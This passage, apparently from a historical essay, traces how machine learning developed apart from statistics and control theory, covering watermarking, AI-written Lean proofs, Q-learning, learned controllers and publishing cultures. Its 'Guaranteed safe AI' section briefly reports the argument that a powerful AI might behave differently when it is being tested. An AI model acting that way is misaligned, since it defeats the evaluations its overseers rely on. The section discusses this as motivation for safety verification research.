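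These are real successes, but they mostly help people train networks and don't yet explain why networks do so well on new data. Simon and his colleagues cite the steam engine, as LeCun did. They also propose changing what counts as theory. Their goal is unambiguous mathematics checked by experiment, rather than worst-case theorems. Tukey asked for something close to this in data analysis in 1962.

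Statisticians have chosen narrower problems. Weijie Su of the University of Pennsylvania argued in *Do Large Language Models (Really) Need Statistical Foundations?* (2025) that these models are too large and opaque for purely mechanical explanations, which leaves room for statistical methods. He expected a collection of separate topics rather than a unifying theory.

One such topic is how to detect machine-written text. In Scott Aaronson's scheme, a secret key gives every possible next word a random number between 0 and 1. If two words are equally likely, the model picks the one with the higher number. The numbers of the chosen words then average 2/3, while those of words chosen by a person who doesn't know the key average 1/2. Over 100 such choices, the difference is nearly six standard errors. A more general rule handles unequal probabilities.

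In 2025, Xiang Li, Su and colleagues worked out in the *Annals of Statistics* how best to combine the numbers into a test. The test's rate of false alarms is known without any model of how people write, because the randomness comes from the key. None of the paper's theorems depends on knowing how a language model works.

### Proofs written by AI

Proofs were scarce in the disputes described so far, because a theorem could take an expert years. Researchers in a discipline that required proofs had to wait for them or use only methods that were easy to analyse. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers written by an AI model. About 45% came with code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof.

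A check like this would have caught the mistake in Adam's proof. OpenAI had to withdraw three of its papers because of a sign error, and none of those three had Lean code. But the computer checks only the statement someone has written in code. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), from a blog on computer-checked mathematics, gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right at first glance: for whole numbers $a$, $b$, $c$ and $n \ge 3$, $a^n + b^n$ never equals $c^n$. In Lean the whole numbers include zero, and $0^3 + 0^3 = 0^3$, so the statement is false.

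Of the 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, about 38 have code that does not state the paper's main result, and OpenAI never claimed that it did. One paper gives the model's proposed proof of an algebra conjecture open since 1960, but the code covers only a corollary. The company Axiom Math has formalised the classification of finite simple groups, but a reader would have to go through about 5,600 lines of definitions to be sure what the computer had proved. Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the hardest definitions.

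A proof checker also can't test whether a theorem's assumptions fit the world. Lean would have accepted the stability theorems that Rohrs and his colleagues criticized in 1982 for their assumptions. Making proofs easier to produce helps researchers meet a referee's demand for a consistency theorem, but it doesn't make the theorem any more relevant to the data.

A proof can also help us understand why a result is true and what might be true next. Mathematicians can use the new tools for this. In *Lean for the working mathematician*, Taylor (2026) describes using AI and Lean to verify and improve his own papers. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) support a large, coordinated effort to put mathematics into languages like Lean, but think a careless effort would probably do lasting damage.

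Theoretical computer scientists have already had to write rules that distinguish being certain of a result from understanding it. *Explaining the New Policies*, written for the 2027 edition of STOC, one of their main conferences, starts from the fact that people can now use AI to solve important open problems without understanding the problem or why it is studied. *STOC 2027 Submissions* lists 1,665 submissions, up from about 800 for each of the two previous editions. Submissions to ICLR, a machine learning conference where experiments count for more than theorems, rose from 20,000 to 60,000 in a year.

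STOC's organisers allow authors and reviewers to use AI, but limit each author to five papers and require a video of 20 to 30 minutes in which an author explains the work. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* allow reviewers to reject a paper for a poor talk without considering its technical merits. A paper with a correct theorem can now be rejected because its authors can't explain it, whereas the reviewer Friedman quoted in 1997 was troubled by a method that came without a theorem.

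## Reinforcement learning beside control theory, 1988 to 2026

Most of the networks in the alchemy dispute only made predictions. A reinforcement learning program also acts, and its actions change what it observes next, so it faces the same problem as a control engineer. In *A Tour of Reinforcement Learning*, Recht (2018) imagines a control engineer objecting that reinforcement learning is simply control theory, yet he found the two communities "practically disjoint".

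### One equation, two uses

Both fields rely on an equation that the American mathematician Richard Bellman published in the 1950s. Let $Q(s,a)$ be the total reward to expect from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and making the best possible choices after that. Rewards that come one step later count for a fraction $\beta$ as much. Then

$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \beta\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max_{a'} Q(s',a')\big],$$

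where $r$ is the immediate reward and $s'$ the next state.

Suppose a machine in good condition earns 10 a day and has a 20% chance of wearing out by the next day. A worn machine earns 4 a day and stays worn, unless its owner gives up a day's earnings and pays 5 to repair it. With $\beta = 0.9$, the equation gives a machine in good condition a value of 77.1. For a worn machine, repair is worth 64.4 and running it unrepaired for another day is worth 62.0, so the owner should repair it.

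A control engineer calculates these values from a model of the plant, which here includes the 20%. A reinforcement learning program can estimate them from trials. In Q-learning, which Chris Watkins described in 1989, the program adjusts its estimate after every trial:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \gamma\,\big[r + \beta\max_{a'}Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\big].$$

Suppose the program's current estimates are 70 for a good machine and 60 for a worn one. Today the good machine earns 10 and wears out, which suggests a value of $10 + 0.9 \times 60 = 64$. With a step size $\gamma$ of 0.1, the estimate for a good machine falls from 70 to 69.4. If the machine had stayed in good condition, the estimate would have risen to 70.3. The program doesn't need to be given the 20% probability of wear, because about a fifth of its trials end with a worn machine.

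Q-learning applies Robbins and Monro's procedure to Bellman's equation. Watkins proved that its estimates converge to the correct values under Robbins and Monro's conditions on the step sizes, if the program keeps trying every action in every state. For example, a program that never repairs a worn machine can't learn what a repair is worth. In 1960, Feldbaum had described the same need for a controller to probe the system it controls.

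*Reinforcement Learning is Direct Adaptive Optimal Control* (Sutton, Barto and Williams, 1991) explained the connection between reinforcement learning and control theory at a control conference, and a control engineering magazine printed the paper the next year. An indirect adaptive controller estimates a model of the plant and uses it to choose actions, while a direct one learns which actions to take without the model. Almost all adaptive controllers, direct or indirect, made the plant follow a path the designer had chosen. But nobody can write down the correct path for every limb of a two-legged robot. It is easier to specify that the robot should move forward, keep its balance and avoid damage, which makes walking a problem in optimal control.

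Sutton and his co-authors pointed out that existing adaptive methods for optimal control were nearly all indirect and had to recompute the best controls at every step. Q-learning needs far less computation, but Watkins's proof that it converges assumed a table with an entry for every state and action. If a robot has six measurements and each can take ten values, the table must cover a million states. A neural network can replace the table, but Sutton and his colleagues conceded that nobody knew whether Q-learning would still be guaranteed to converge.

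### Optimal but unstable

A policy, or rule for choosing actions, can be optimal and still be a bad controller. Vernade, Eberhard and colleagues (2026) write in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control* that reinforcement learning researchers nearly always seek the optimum, while control theorists have historically put stability first.

Sometimes the two goals coincide. Let $s$ be an error that a controller can change directly, so that $s_{t+1} = s_t + a_t$, and let each step cost $s_t^2 + a_t^2$, with no discount. The best rule is $a_t = -0.618\,s_t$, which removes about 62% of the error at each step, and the total remaining cost is $1.618\,s_t^2$. The remaining cost falls at each step by exactly that step's cost, so it never rises, and the engineer can use it without extra work as the energy-like quantity that Lyapunov's method requires to prove stability.

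Discounting can break this link. Suppose the error grows by 10% a step if left alone, so $s_{t+1} = 1.1\,s_t + a_t$. Each step carries a penalty of $s_t^2 + 100\,a_t^2$, and the discount factor is $\beta = 0.8$. The best rule is then about $a_t = -0.08\,s_t$, which lets the error grow by 2% a step forever, because the discount gives little weight to errors far in the future. A learning program that finds this rule has solved its problem, but a control engineer would reject the rule. Without the discount, the best rule is stable.

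Vernade and her colleagues trace the two fields' different priorities to where people in each field work. Reinforcement learning developed in computer science, where a program can crash a simulated robot millions of times without damaging any equipment, and researchers judge methods by their scores on standard tasks. Control engineers work on physical plants, and they typically expect a valuable contribution to include a mathematical guarantee of stability or safety.

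### How control engineers received neural networks

Control engineers took an early interest in neural networks. Antsaklis (1990), in *Neural Networks in Control Systems*, introduced eleven articles in *IEEE Control Systems Magazine*. The magazine had already run special sections on neural networks in each of the two previous years. Antsaklis wrote that "the jury is still out" and thought that networks would last if they solved problems that other methods had failed to solve, but would otherwise be a "fast-fading novelty".

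In one article, Derrick Nguyen and Bernard Widrow, the co-inventor of Adaline, trained a network to simulate a trailer truck, then used that simulation to train a second network until it could back the truck up to a loading dock. In another, Robert Sanner and David Akin used a network to control the pitch of an underwater robot. It behaved as their simulations had predicted, but they found that a single microprocessor could take unacceptably long to compute the network's output.

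Antsaklis left out complete proofs and emphasised applications, though he ended by insisting that control engineers study networks with "mathematical rigor in the tradition of our discipline". So he wanted theorems but did not require them for publication.

Kumpati Narendra of Yale shows even more clearly that control theorists did not reject everything that lacked a proof. He had co-written some of the main stability proofs for adaptive control. In 1990 he and Kannan Parthasarathy published what became one of the best-known papers on neural networks in control. They supported their designs with simulations and listed the theoretical questions still open.

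The proofs came soon afterwards. In 1992 Sanner and Jean-Jacques Slotine of MIT published one for networks whose hidden units are fixed bumps, so that only the output weights change. A simplified version shows what such a proof requires. Let the plant be

$$\frac{dy}{dt} = g(y) + u,$$

where the designer doesn't know $g$ and wants to hold $y$ at zero. Assume that some weights $w$ make the network's output $w\cdot\varphi(y)$ match $g(y)$ to within 0.1. The controller uses its current weights $\hat{w}$ to cancel $g$ and adds ordinary feedback:

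$$u = -5y - \hat{w}\cdot\varphi(y), \qquad \frac{d\hat{w}}{dt} = \gamma\,y\,\varphi(y).$$

Now let $V = y^2 + \|\hat{w}-w\|^2/\gamma$. The terms containing $\hat{w} - w$ cancel, as they did in the proof for the aircraft controller, and

$$\frac{dV}{dt} \le -10y^2 + 0.2\,|y|.$$

This is negative whenever $|y|$ exceeds 0.02. If the weights stop changing once $|y|$ is smaller than that, they can't drift away.

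The assumption that the network can match $g$ to within 0.1 holds only in the region that the bumps cover, so the designer needs another way to keep the plant there. If one variable needs ten bumps, six variables need a million. The designer must also know the size of the mismatch in advance. Annaswamy and Fradkov list many later papers on controlling nonlinear plants with networks, so the subject had a place in control theory throughout the 1990s.

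Paul Werbos, the early advocate of backpropagation, later ran a funding programme at the US National Science Foundation and still thought control theorists were doing too little. In an appeal from about 2002 in *Neural Networks for Control*, he said his division had long wanted more proposals grounded in control theory. He argued that many users of controllers would choose the lowest probability of an accident in a realistic simulation over an iron-clad guarantee that would hold "if only the world were simple and linear". His need to ask for proposals suggests that control theorists neglected this work more than they opposed it.

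Werbos also criticised computer scientists. He wrote that reinforcement learning had become "amazingly popular" in AI, but that its simple model-free methods, which learn without a model of the system being controlled, scaled badly to large problems.

### When learning diverges

By then theorists knew that replacing the table with an approximation could make Q-learning and similar methods fail. Baird (1995) gave an example in which the weights grow without limit, even though the approximation is linear and can represent the right answer exactly.

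A system with two states is enough to show the problem. It alternates between them and never earns a reward, so both are worth zero. The program estimates their values as $w$ and $2w$, which are correct if $w = 0$. Let $\beta = 0.9$ and $\gamma = 0.1$.

- In the first state, the estimate is $w$ and the trial suggests $0.9 \times 2w = 1.8w$. The program increases $w$ by 8%.
- In the second state, the estimate is $2w$ and the trial suggests $0.9w$. The program reduces $w$ by 22%.

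If the program learns from each state as the system visits it, $w$ shrinks by about 16% a round. If it learns only from the first state, perhaps because someone gave it selective recordings, $w$ grows about 2,200-fold in 100 updates.

As a remedy, Baird proposed reducing the square of the discrepancy by true gradient descent. In the first state the discrepancy is $0.8w$, so each update shrinks $w$ by 6.4%. Baird's method converges but can be very slow.

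The theorem that explains the example came from control theory. John Tsitsiklis and Benjamin Van Roy, at MIT's Laboratory for Information and Decision Systems, studied temporal-difference learning, a relative of Q-learning that Richard Sutton had introduced in 1988 to estimate the value of each state under a fixed policy. *An Analysis of Temporal-Difference Learning with Function Approximation* (1997) proved that the method converges with probability one if the approximation is linear and the program learns from states in the order the system visits them. The paper appeared in *IEEE Transactions on Automatic Control*, a leading control journal.

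They also proved a limit on the error. For the simplest version of the method with $\beta = 0.9$, the typical error is at most ten times the smallest error the chosen approximation allows. In an earlier conference paper, Tsitsiklis and Van Roy (1996) discussed two counterexamples showing what can go wrong if the program samples states differently or if the approximation is nonlinear, as a neural network is.

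In 1996, Tsitsiklis and his MIT colleague Dimitri Bertsekas had published *Neuro-Dynamic Programming*, a book on the whole subject. According to *Patterns, predictions, and actions*, the 1996 book's mathematical framework is the one that most resembles reinforcement learning today. So control theorists supplied a good part of the theory of reinforcement learning, though computer scientists did most of the experiments.

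### Backgammon without a guarantee

One of those experiments, already a famous success, was TD-Gammon, a backgammon program that Gerald Tesauro of IBM developed in the early 1990s. He used temporal-difference learning to train a network to estimate the chance of winning from each position, and the program chose the move that led to the best estimate. After 1.5 million training games against itself, one version lost to Bill Robertie, a former world champion, by a single point over forty games. Leading players changed some of their opening moves after studying its play.

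No theorem covered TD-Gammon, because its network was nonlinear and its policy changed as it learned. Gordon's *Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation Converges to a Region* (2000) proved that the weights in the algorithm Tesauro used can't diverge, though they may oscillate forever within a bounded region. But the theorem is for linear approximations, so it doesn't apply to Tesauro's network.

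TD-Gammon's success may be partly due to backgammon itself. In 1996, Jordan Pollack and Alan Blair took a similar network, changed its weights at random, and moved the weights towards the changed version whenever that version won a few games. This crude method produced a respectable player, although much weaker than TD-Gammon. They suggested that backgammon suits learning by self-play, partly because the dice keep leading the players into new positions.

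Tesauro would have lost a great deal by waiting for a proof, and the only risk in going ahead was a program that lost at backgammon. Baird's example of divergence was a reason to be careful in other applications, but it could not show how common divergence was.

### Random search and linear plants

Two decades later, Recht and his colleagues at Berkeley asked how much of the progress in reinforcement learning came from its increasingly complicated methods. The most popular tests required simulated robots to learn to run. In *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning*, Mania, Guy and Recht (2018) trained these robots with random search, a method whose basic form was at least fifty years old.

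Their policy computed each motor command as a weighted sum of the robot's measurements, without a neural network. To improve the weights $M$, the program chooses a random direction $\delta$, runs the robot once with $M + \nu\delta$ and once with $M - \nu\delta$, and moves $M$ towards the version that received more reward, by an amount proportional to the difference in reward. Mania and colleagues averaged over many directions and added three refinements, such as dividing each step by the standard deviation of the rewards.

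This method needed as few trials as the best published methods, or fewer. On the hardest task, a simulated humanoid, some of its policies earned an average reward above 11,500, the highest reported until then. Half of 100 training runs passed a reward of 6,000 within 21 minutes on one machine with 48 processors, compared with about a day for a popular method that trained a network.

The other runs took longer, and results varied widely with the random numbers that started each run. Most papers had reported fewer than ten runs per method, too few to rank methods reliably. The experiment weakened the benchmark, because a linear rule could solve tasks that researchers had used to justify elaborate networks. But it doesn't show that networks are unnecessary for robots that must work from camera images.

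Recht's group also wanted a test with a known answer, so they chose linear systems with quadratic costs, like the example $s_{t+1} = s_t + a_t$. In his 2018 survey, Recht reported that model-free methods were considerably less effective on such systems than fitting a model and using it.

In 2017 Sarah Dean, Horia Mania and three colleagues, including Recht, worked out how much data the model needs. They assumed Gaussian disturbances and studied a cautious controller, designed to allow for errors in the model. They proved that the gap between its performance and the best possible shrinks at least as fast as $1/\sqrt{N}$, where $N$ is the number of experiments. In 2019 Mania, Stephen Tu and Recht showed that a controller designed as if the fitted model were exact does even better once there are enough data, because its gap shrinks as $1/N$.

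The example shows why. If the engineer overestimates the effect of each action by 10%, the resulting rule has a cost 0.14% higher than that of the best rule. With a 20% overestimate, the gap is 0.54%, about four times as large. The extra cost grows with the square of the model's error, and that square typically falls as $1/N$.

Engineers had trusted fitted models in this way since the 1960s, for instance to fly satellites. In *What We've Learned to Control*, Recht (2020) admitted that the new mathematics had only shown that fifty years of practice was about as good as possible on this problem. He also compared two robots that learned to catch a ball in a cup. One used deep reinforcement learning, took three days to train and needed a cup the size of a wastepaper basket. The other used model predictive control, which repeatedly plans a short way ahead, in this case using Newton's laws, and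 it caught the ball in an ordinary toy cup. Two demonstrations prove little, but they were a fair reason to ask why machine learning theorists paid so little attention to model predictive control.

### Learned controllers outside the simulator

Reinforcement learning soon did much better on physical machines. In 2022 DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center in Lausanne used a network to control the plasma in a tokamak, an experimental fusion reactor. The network read the magnetic sensors and set the voltages of 19 coils 10,000 times a second. It held the plasma in several shapes, including two separate droplets at once. The researchers trained it in a simulator and penalised it for entering conditions where they knew the simulator was inaccurate.

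In the same year, a four-legged robot from ETH Zurich completed an hour-long Alpine hike in about the time recommended for people. In 2023 a racing drone called Swift, from the University of Zurich, won 15 of 25 races against three human champions. Four of its ten defeats followed a collision with the opponent, and four a collision with a gate.

Yunlong Song and colleagues in Zurich then compared reinforcement learning with optimal control on the same racing task. Reinforcement learning won because it optimised progress through the gates directly, not because it was better at optimising a given objective. The optimal controller planned a path and then followed it, so a disturbance could leave it following a path that no longer made sense. Sutton and his co-authors had made a similar argument about walking robots in 1991.

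These controllers still relied on models, because engineers trained them in simulators. Recht (2026), in *Reticulating Splines*, calls this optimal control without bothering to write down the equations of motion. No simulator is exactly right, so engineers usually vary the friction, masses and other quantities at random and look for a policy that works across the range. The method depends on choosing the ranges well, and Recht asks what the right distribution of friction coefficients could be. When a robot fails outdoors, engineers add the cause to the simulator and train again.

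The researchers offered no stability proofs for these networks. They relied on simulation, repeated trials and settings where a failure did little harm. A drone that hits a gate breaks a propeller. Airliners have to be far more reliable, and Recht's 2020 survey of open problems mentions failure rates of about one in a billion. Engineers would need about three billion hours of testing without a failure to show, with 95% confidence and by testing alone, that a system fails at most once per billion hours on average.

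Engineers can check a simple supervisor that overrides the network instead of checking the network itself. Suppose a learned program drives a car at 20 m/s, and the brakes can slow it by 8 m/s every second. The car can stop in $20^2/(2 \times 8) = 25$ metres, plus 10 metres if the supervisor takes half a second to react. If the supervisor brakes whenever an obstacle comes within 35 metres, the car won't hit a stationary obstacle, whatever the network does. On ice that reduces the braking to 2 m/s every second, the car needs 110 metres to stop, so braking at 35 metres would be too late.

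Aviation engineers call this run-time assurance, and the standards body ASTM has published a standard practice for it. They have also kept people ready to take over. When the US Air Force let machine learning programs fly the X-62A, a modified F-16, in mock dogfights against a crewed F-16 in 2023, safety pilots sat on board the X-62A. The flights had an experimental approval for one research aircraft, which is much weaker than the certification an airliner needs.

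### Data, models and rigour

Robert Bitmead, a control theorist in San Diego, thinks enthusiasm for data has gone too far. In *The Milieu, Science & Logic of Feedback Control* (2025), he objects to methods that take whatever data are available and ignore how the plant produced them. A new controller changes how the plant behaves, so engineers collect data under one set of conditions and use them under another.

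A small calculation supports him. Suppose a plant obeys $s_{t+1} = As_t + Ba_t$ and an existing controller sets $a_t = -0.5\,s_t$. The error halves at each step, which fits both $A = 1$, $B = 1$ and $A = 2$, $B = 3$, and the engineer can't tell them apart from any amount of such data. If the engineer now raises the gain from 0.5 to 1.2, the first plant multiplies the error by −0.2 at each step and settles quickly, while the second multiplies it by −1.6 and becomes unstable. To find out which plant it is, the engineer has to do an experiment, such as adding small random pushes to the controls.

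Bitmead accepts that machine learning suits some applications, and one of his industrial examples is an instrument trained on data. He says the choice depends partly on the engineer's "appetite for failure". His strongest objections do not apply to the Zurich robots, whose designers built in a great deal of physics through the simulator. He also finds it sobering that, after decades of effort, his own field has so few adaptive controllers in operation outside telecommunications.

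Recht has become more critical of both fields. In *At least it's an ethos?* (2026), he writes that optimal control gives "a false sense of interpretability and rigor". Engineers can solve the linear problem with quadratic costs exactly, but most larger problems require approximations, and then nobody can be sure the program has solved the original problem. For the linear case, he recalls Doyle's counterexample. He concludes that real robustness comes from engineering expertise and years of simulation and pilot programmes.

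This is convincing about optimality but less so about proofs in general. The theorems of robust control address the weakness Doyle found, though Recht complains that they are difficult and seldom taught. Vernade and her colleagues are more hopeful about combining the two traditions. They let a reinforcement learning program decide how a simulated robot should run. An adaptive controller, the only one of the two with a stability theory, makes each joint follow the program's instructions and compensates for changes in the robot.

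### Guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want guarantees for AI systems far more general than those that control a robot's joints. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and fifteen colleagues, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, proposes building such guarantees from three components. A world model describes how the AI's actions affect the world, a specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a proof that, according to the model, the AI meets the specification. In the braking example, the world model includes the strength of the brakes, and the specification forbids hitting an obstacle.

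Dalrymple and his co-authors argue that tests can't cover everything a powerful AI might do, especially if it behaves differently when it is being tested. They allow the proof to give an upper limit on the probability of harm instead of certainty. In 2024 Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency committed £59 million to a programme led by Dalrymple to develop the tools.

Andrew Dickson replied in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that a proof is about symbols, and its conclusion is only as good as the match between those symbols and the world. Engineers know a lot about brakes, but nobody has a model of the human body detailed enough to prove that a new DNA sequence is harmless. Dickson also doubted that anyone could measure the world precisely enough to set such a model's starting conditions.

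For example, if a proof limits the chance of a disaster to one in a million when the world model is right, but there is a 1% chance that the model omits something important, the proof can't bring the guaranteed limit on the overall risk much below 1%. Dalrymple and his co-authors propose world models that represent their own uncertainty, but such a model can't include every possibility its designers have overlooked.

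By December 2026, AI models were writing machine-checked proofs in large numbers, so the verifier looks much more feasible than it did in 2024. Making proofs easier to produce doesn't provide the world model or the specification. No developer has published a certificate of this kind for a general-purpose AI model.

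## Other explanations for the separation

Machine learning did not fit naturally into computer science either. *Between the Booms*, a Communications of the ACM column on the history of AI, reports that neural networks had vanished from AI textbooks by the 1980s. Most people who studied them worked in engineering, physics or psychology. At Manchester, the AI group's two neural network specialists argued with a colleague so committed to formal logic that he wanted AI to stand for "automated inference". By the mid-1990s, however, Manchester taught neural networks in its second-year AI courses, and the new standard textbook covered them in one of its 27 chapters.

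We need to explain why statisticians and control theorists left much of the subject to others, and why computer scientists, after pushing part of it out of their own field, took it back. The demand for proofs and noise models is mainly relevant to the first question.

### The quarrel inside AI

*Neurons spike back* (Cardon, Cointet and Mazières, 2018) treats the history as a rivalry between connectionists, who train networks, and symbolists, who program rules and logic. According to the paper, the symbolists long "mocked and ostracized" the connectionists, who came back once they had massive data sets and enough computing power.

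They support this with counts from a large index of academic publications. They used search terms to find 106,278 connectionist publications and 65,522 symbolic ones, and compared how often researchers cited each group over time. They also mapped the hundred most cited authors in 27,656 publications that mention artificial intelligence, and the map splits cleanly into two clusters.

The counts are rough. One of the search terms for symbolic AI is "minimax", which statisticians and control theorists also use for methods with the best worst-case performance. Some of the publications counted as symbolic therefore probably have nothing to do with AI. The two clusters are good evidence of a division within AI, but the map can't include statisticians who ignored AI.

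I think this account makes it harder to explain why the older disciplines neglected neural networks. For about fifteen years after 1970, most AI researchers did not want to work on them, so statisticians or control theorists could have taken them up with little competition.

### Machines and data

Jones attributes the separation mainly to the data that practitioners worked with. He calls their attitude instrumentalism, meaning that they judged a rule by its predictions and did not ask whether it described a real process. In his account, this attitude came from engineers and consultants who had large, messy data sets and customers who wanted answers. In the early 1960s, for example, engineers at Philco, a division of Ford, worked under a US Army contract on recognising features such as tanks in photographs. The Army had little use for a theory of how the pixels arose. The National Security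 Agency supported IBM's work on data storage, and airline reservation systems began to accumulate customer records.

Neil Lawrence, a machine learning researcher, draws a similar contrast in *Data Science*. Classical statisticians designed experiments to answer a question, whereas data scientists mostly work with data collected by happenstance. An experimenter who assigns treatments at random has created some of the randomness in the data and knows how it works, but nobody has that knowledge about customer records. If Jones and Lawrence are right, the data that statisticians usually saw partly explains their attachment to noise models and their distrust of methods without one.

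Access to machines mattered too. IBM's speech group trained its programs on 100 million words of legal documents, which the company had transcribed while defending itself against antitrust suits. By 1984 the group had a system with a vocabulary of 5,000 words, but a mainframe took all night to process each sentence. Few university departments could have afforded that. Jelinek's method contained an elaborate noise model, so statisticians had no objection to it in principle.

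A lack of computers is a much worse explanation for control theory, because at least one leading group of control engineers had some of the best computers in the world. That group, now MIT's Laboratory for Information and Decision Systems (LIDS), began in 1940 as the Servomechanisms Laboratory, according to LIDS's *Our history*. Its engineers built Whirlwind, a digital computer meant to simulate aircraft, and contributed to the development of magnetic core memory. In the 1950s they automated the programming of machine tools.

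Having a computer also doesn't mean knowing how to do a hard calculation on it. A reader's comment under an article in the American Statistical Association's magazine gives an example. In 1969 Ivan Fellegi and Alan Sunter published a probability model for record linkage, which means deciding whether two records belong to the same person. Suppose two records of the same person agree on the surname 95% of the time, and records of different people agree 1% of the time. An agreement then multiplies the odds of a match by 95, and other details, such as the date of birth, multiply them again.

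The statistics is simple, but two files of a million records each contain a trillion possible pairs. If the program compares only records with the same postcode, and each file has 100 records in each of 10,000 postcodes, 100 million pairs remain. The program also has to recognise that Smith and Smyth may be the same name. According to the reader, computer scientists have almost entirely taken over this computational work. Statisticians had already published the noise model in their own leading journal, so neither the lack of a model nor hostile referees can explain why they lost the work.

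### Money, students and posts

That comment appeared below a complaint by Norman Matloff, who had moved from a statistics department to a computer science department at the University of California, Davis. In *Statistics Losing Ground to Computer Science*, he says that research money, faculty posts, the best graduate students and policymakers' attention were going disproportionately to computer science. He thought this was a waste because computer scientists tended to do statistics poorly, publishing fast, changing topics often and seldom reading the statistical literature. He once asked a new PhD from a top department why she had chosen a particular prior distribution. She had taken it from her adviser and was baffled that anyone would ask.

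Matloff gives no figures, and the other evidence on money is mostly anecdotal. When *Statistics vs. Machine Learning, fight!* reprinted Tibshirani's joke about grants of $1,000,000 and $50,000, a reader who had worked at Carnegie Mellon University attributed the difference to computer scientists there paying much of their own salaries from grants, which freed them from some teaching. The reader guessed that statisticians taught three or four courses a year and machine learning researchers one or two. On these numbers, the larger grant would give researchers a good deal more time, though it would not fund twenty times as much research.

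Another statistician, Daniel Normolle of the University of Pittsburgh, commented on Matloff's article that he had heard of a large internal competition for work on big data from which statisticians would be barred. "Apparently, we move too slow and are not sufficiently enthusiastic," he wrote. This is hearsay, but it suggests that statisticians could also be the ones excluded.

These accounts date from a time when machine learning was already successful and its success was attracting money. They help explain why computer science got so far ahead after about 1990. For the 1960s, the military contracts that Jones describes are better evidence, although they went more to engineers than to computer scientists.

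One of Matloff's examples is a well-known computer science paper on learning from a mixture of labelled and unlabelled data. He complains that it cites none of the statistical work on the problem, which goes back to 1977. But Wasserman lists this problem among the topics that machine learning researchers dominate and statisticians mostly ignore. Both can be right if a few statisticians worked on it early and their colleagues didn't take it up.

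Wasserman's own work on the problem shows what statisticians could have added. Suppose we have a million web pages with pictures of cats or dogs and have labelled only 100 by hand. There were many heuristic methods for using the other 999,900 pages, but it was unclear when they helped. Wasserman and two colleagues proved that such methods can help greatly if the data cluster near a simple shape and the labels vary smoothly along it. A constant in their theorem measures how favourable the data are. With 21 measurements per page, it can lie anywhere between 0, the best case, and 18. Suppose we now increase the number of labelled pages from 100 to 10,000. For a method that also uses enough unlabelled pages, the error bound falls tenfold if the constant is 2, but only about 2.3-fold if it is 9. For methods restricted to labelled pages, the theorem's lower limit on the worst-case error falls only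 1.6-fold.

### Journals and conferences

Wasserman put much of the blame on publishing. A statistician thinks over an idea, proves some results and submits a paper to a journal, and the process can take years. Machine learning researchers write for a few conferences a year with fixed deadlines, and anyone who misses a deadline may see a rival publish first. He thought the pressure was good for the field, and that the best conference papers were as deep as those in journals.

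Publication delays are easy to find in statistics. Hastie and his co-authors circulated their analysis of double descent in March 2019, and the *Annals of Statistics* published it in April 2022. Anyone could read it online in the meantime, so the delay harmed the authors' careers more than the spread of their ideas.

Wasserman's argument is partly about careers. He had served on hiring committees in both fields and found it easy to choose candidates in machine learning, who had written many papers with many co-authors. A new statistics PhD had little more than a thesis and "a few papers that bear their advisor's footprint". He also wanted statistics departments to stop teaching "antiques", such as finding the best unbiased estimator, and to teach convex optimisation and Vapnik-Chervonenkis theory.

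A drawback of fast reviewing is that acceptance depends heavily on luck. In 2014, when the NIPS conference received 1,678 papers, its programme chairs, Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, sent 166 of them to two separate committees. Each committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. If they had chosen at random, they would have rejected about three-quarters, so the process was better than chance. Submissions to the conference passed 21,000 in 2025.

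The conference culture cannot have caused the original separation, because NIPS began only in 1987, more than twenty years after AI and pattern recognition had gone to different departments. It could have kept the fields apart afterwards. Slow journal publication was also partly a result of the demand for proofs, since proving results is one of the steps that Wasserman lists. Without that step, papers would have been quicker to write but not to review.

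### Old tools, new profession

Cosma Shalizi, who holds positions in both statistics and machine learning, doubts that the two differ much in substance. The blog post *Cosma Shalizi on machine learning, AI* (2018) quotes his remark that "90% of machine learning is a rebranding of nonparametric regression". Nonparametric regression means estimating the average of $y$ for each $x$ without assuming a formula such as a straight line. Nearest-neighbour prediction is one example, and one can see decision trees and neural networks as others.

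On this view, the separation was between professions, and computer scientists took up tools that statisticians already had, renamed them, and won the students and employers. A reader of Matloff's article similarly estimated that at least four-fifths of the papers at machine learning conferences were basically statistics, though done with computational methods beyond many statisticians. Both estimates are impressions. Reinforcement learning fits this description poorly, because the program's own actions determine what data it gets.

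If Shalizi is right, the demand for proofs explains less than it seems to, since statisticians had been proving theorems about nonparametric regression since 1951. But a change of name doesn't explain why the newcomers won. We still need the computers, the money or the freedom to publish without a theorem to explain that.

### Could either discipline have taken it in?

The ideal test would compare similar disciplines that differed only in their attitude to proofs and noise models. No such comparison exists, but comparing national traditions is a rough substitute.

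In France, Jean-Paul Benzécri built a powerful school of *analyse des données* (data analysis), which used computers to explore and describe data. In Japan, Hayashi Chikio developed a "Science of Data" and called mathematical statistics "good-for-nothing and not understandable". If the insistence on noise models had been the main obstacle, these schools should have been well placed to take over machine learning. They didn't, perhaps because Benzécri's school aimed at description more than prediction. The Soviet control institutes kept their emphasis on theorems and still took up learning. These countries differed in many other ways, including their access to computers, but the comparison counts against the strong claim that proofs and noise models were the decisive cause of the separation.

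Cases of partial absorption are more informative. Control theorists have their own field for learning from data, called system identification, which estimates a plant's equations from records of its inputs and outputs. Åström and Torsten Bohlin brought maximum likelihood into the field in 1965, and Lennart Ljung's 1987 textbook became the standard reference. Researchers in the field mostly kept the noise model.

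Suppose a plant obeys

$$s_{t+1} = 0.9\,s_t + b\,a_t,$$

where $a_t$ is a random control signal and the state $s_t$ has variance 1. The sensor adds independent noise with variance 0.25 to each reading. If an engineer fits the equation to the readings by least squares, the estimate of 0.9 tends to

$$0.9 \times \frac{1}{1 + 0.25} = 0.72,$$

however many data there are. Yet 0.72 is the better number for predicting the next reading from the current one. Its average squared error is 0.41, compared with 0.45 for the true value, because it allows for the noise in the current reading. A test set would favour the wrong plant. The engineer would think that disturbances lose half their size in about two steps, when they really take between six and seven. To recover 0.9, one has to say where the noise enters.

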